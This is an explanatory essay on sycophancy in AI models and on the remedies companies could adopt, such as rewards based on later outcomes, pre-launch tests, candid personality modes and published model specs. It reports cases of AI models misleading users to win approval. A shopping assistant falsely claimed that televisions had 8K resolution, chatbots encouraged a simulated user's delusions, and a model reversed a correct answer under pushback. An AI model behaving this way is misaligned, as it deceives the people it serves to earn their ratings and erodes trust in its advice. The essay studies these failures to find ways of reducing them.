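One way to change the reward is to have people rate advice after they have seen how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with a shopping assistant that could see every product's features and price, while the customer had to ask about them. They trained small, freely available Llama models on ratings from simulated customers. Some customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, while others rated it after a larger model simulated the outcome and showed them whether the product they had chosen met their needs.

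When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell. In one conversation, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three models on offer had that resolution. This assistant said that two of them did, while the assistant trained on later ratings said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. In the table, the value of a choice is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

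| Assistant trained on | Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | Rating once the outcome was known | Value of the choice | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally well straight after the chat, as the gap of 0.05 is well within chance. A company that switched to later ratings would have lost nothing in a short trial, and a shop would have gained from fewer returns, but the company would have seen no reason to switch from the short trial alone.

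With simulated outcomes, the company doesn't have to wait for real ones. Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making a product sound better than it is. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. If it predicted that every market stall would make money, training would favour an assistant that recommended them all.

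Training on later ratings suits questions that eventually get an answer, and many quarrels never get one. On a general test of sycophancy, training on later shopping ratings lowered one model's score only from 68.5 to 66.7 per cent, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70. The models tested are also far smaller and older than today's assistants. Later ratings can also understate what the comfort was worth to a user, because someone who rates the advice after her stall has failed may forget how much she enjoyed her confidence beforehand.

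### Goals other than return visits

OpenAI already says it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about how long they spend, although it still tracks how often they return. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a larger change, in which companies whose assistants give personal advice would offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users who opted in would answer questions days or weeks later about whether they regretted a decision, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards a goal.

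One example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages show romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep her from facing the situation, and no rating of a single answer would reveal that. A company could train against this by comparing whole conversations and preferring those that led to less regret, but it would need a lot of follow-up data. It would be easier to score each answer for signs that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider the other person's view, but someone would first have to check that those signs predict better outcomes.

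This is a proposal, and Anderson and colleagues report no trial of it. The commercial cost could be considerable, especially for a company that sells advertising, because a user who has solved her problem has less reason to come back.

Follow-up surveys can also miss the people who matter most, those who regret the advice they got and cancel before being surveyed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users come to regret the advice, and half of them cancel. Even if everyone who remains answers, only about 5 per cent will report regret, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The surveys would also collect sensitive information about people's lives, so Anderson and colleagues want them to be voluntary and to ask for as little as possible.

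### Tests before launch

OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy and later promised to add one. Such a test doesn't change what training rewards, so it helps only if a bad result can stop a launch the company expects to be popular.

404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes how a team from the City University of New York and King's College London played a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more cautious. The companies behind these assistants compete for the same customers, which suggests that the market doesn't force them all to fail the test. But delusions are an extreme case, and a model that handles them well may still praise a weak business plan.

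A company also has to decide what to test. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a false claim, praising someone too much and withholding criticism. A model could avoid one of these faults and still show the others. A test that counted only disagreement would give top marks to a model that contradicted everybody, so a company needs to include cases where the user is right.

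Test conditions can also differ from real use. Researchers almost never test the apps and websites that people use, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). *DelusionEval* (2026) criticises earlier tests of delusional conversations for not using real users' chats. Real chats would be more convincing but are private. Researchers quoted by Stanford University (2026) suggest that companies could add filters to detect harmful conversations as they happen, but acknowledge that privacy may be an obstacle to this too.

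Running the tests is easy compared with acting on the results. A strict test might have blocked even the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI went back to, and users would then have gone without its improvements in mathematics and coding.

### Instructions not to agree, and personality settings

Changing an assistant's instructions is much quicker than retraining it. Lee reports that in a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, publicised in October 2026, a single instruction not to simply agree cut answers that went along with a delusion by 73.8 per cent. That reduction is relative, so if 40 per cent of answers had gone along with the delusion before, about 10 per cent still would. The simulation also involved no real users, who could get annoyed and leave.

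In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people were less satisfied with a chatbot instructed to judge claims on their merits, although it was more accurate. To use such an instruction, a company would have to believe that customers would eventually value the accuracy, or find a way for the chatbot to disagree that bothered them less.

Personality settings leave the choice to the user. OpenAI offers a "candid" style as well as a "friendly" one, and users can write their own instructions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. About 8 per cent of the discussion concerned custom instructions to reduce flattery. One user had set ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and said it now did so gently. Others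 asked questions that gave no hint of the answer they hoped for, or skipped over the compliments in the replies.

Such settings cost a company little and may help it keep customers, since some users in the study had switched assistants to escape the flattery. But a setting mostly helps people who already know there is a problem. A user who believes her assistant is honest has no reason to look for a candid mode or for the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose. They add that if training keeps rewarding approval, it will keep undermining the settings. A "candid" style might then make an assistant blunter without making it more willing to tell a user that she is wrong.

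Personalisation raises a similar issue, and researchers quoted by Zewe suggest letting users turn it down during long conversations.

### Published rules of behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within limits OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

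For the woman with the market stall, these values could conflict. If she asks the assistant to tell her the plan is brilliant, following her instruction would mean praising it, but honesty would call for a warning. If she asks for an honest opinion, both values call for the warning. A harder case, and a common one, is when she describes the plan excitedly and asks for help with a logo. An assistant could help with the logo and mention the rent in a sentence, or reasonably leave the rent out because she hadn't asked about it.

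Rules like these affect a model only if the company trains and tests it on them. OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite its existing guideline against sycophancy. Anthropic uses its constitution to grade answers in training, which is a more direct way to make rules affect a model, though it depends on the grading model's judgement.

Publication also lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its product. A mismatch can embarrass the company or, where consumer law applies, cost it money. The comparison would be more useful if companies also published their commercial goals. Anderson and colleagues ask companies to disclose whether each mode aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. A company that chose between versions partly by how often users returned would then have to admit it, and could lose some users' trust.

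### Would people keep a candid default?

A company could make candour the default and let people switch it off. This would reach naive users, who never look for such a setting. There seem to be no published figures on how many people would leave it on.

People often accept the default, as most ChatGPT users seem to have done when newer models replaced GPT-4o. But in the news app experiment, where the controls were easy to find, readers spent most of their time away from the default version. How long users kept a candid default might therefore depend on how prominently the company displayed the option to change it.

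Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5 per cent of the Reddit discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while 10 per cent was positive about it or related behaviour. Both figures are rough, because they come from counting words and because people who never noticed the flattery had little reason to post. Some people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health valued the validation. Some of them credited ChatGPT with helping them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, so an assistant that challenged everyone by default could take that help away.

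The switch would also reduce the company's losses. Suppose subscribers are worth an average of $200 each, and a fifth of them dislike candour so much that their value falls to $100 because they cancel sooner. Without a switch, the average falls to $180. If three quarters of those who dislike candour turn it off and then stay as long as before, the average is $195. The company recovers most of the money by giving flattery back to the people who most wanted it, who may also be the people it misleads most. They would at least have chosen it, whereas nobody now asks users to choose.

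A company could test how strong the pull towards flattery is by giving randomly chosen new subscribers a candid default, with the same visible switch as everyone else, and tracking their settings and renewals for a year. If few of them switched it off and the group renewed as often as other new subscribers, the pull would be weaker than companies seem to fear. But people who dislike a candid assistant can move to a competitor, so a trial at one company would show how many left, but not what would happen if every assistant were candid.

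### Giving bad news kindly

Candour would put people off much less if they mainly wanted to feel understood and would accept bad news from an assistant that understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that sympathy was a large part of the sycophantic assistant's appeal.

Cheng and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because a friendly tone alone did not win people over. But the critical replies in their study told people that they had behaved badly. A reply that sympathised with a user's anger at her sister and asked how the sister might see the quarrel, without condemning the user, might have done better.

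Companies may find it hard to train assistants to be sympathetic without also making them too agreeable. Chandra and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Since users' ratings don't separate kindness from agreement, a company would also have to penalise unjustified agreement in training.

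Some of the validation people value is accurate, however. A mental health worker in Noshin's study praised GPT-4o for telling people that it had taken courage to seek support, which is often true. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and an earlier model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reply was both reassuring and frank, and it showed close attention to what the user had said. Anthropic does not report whether the user liked it.
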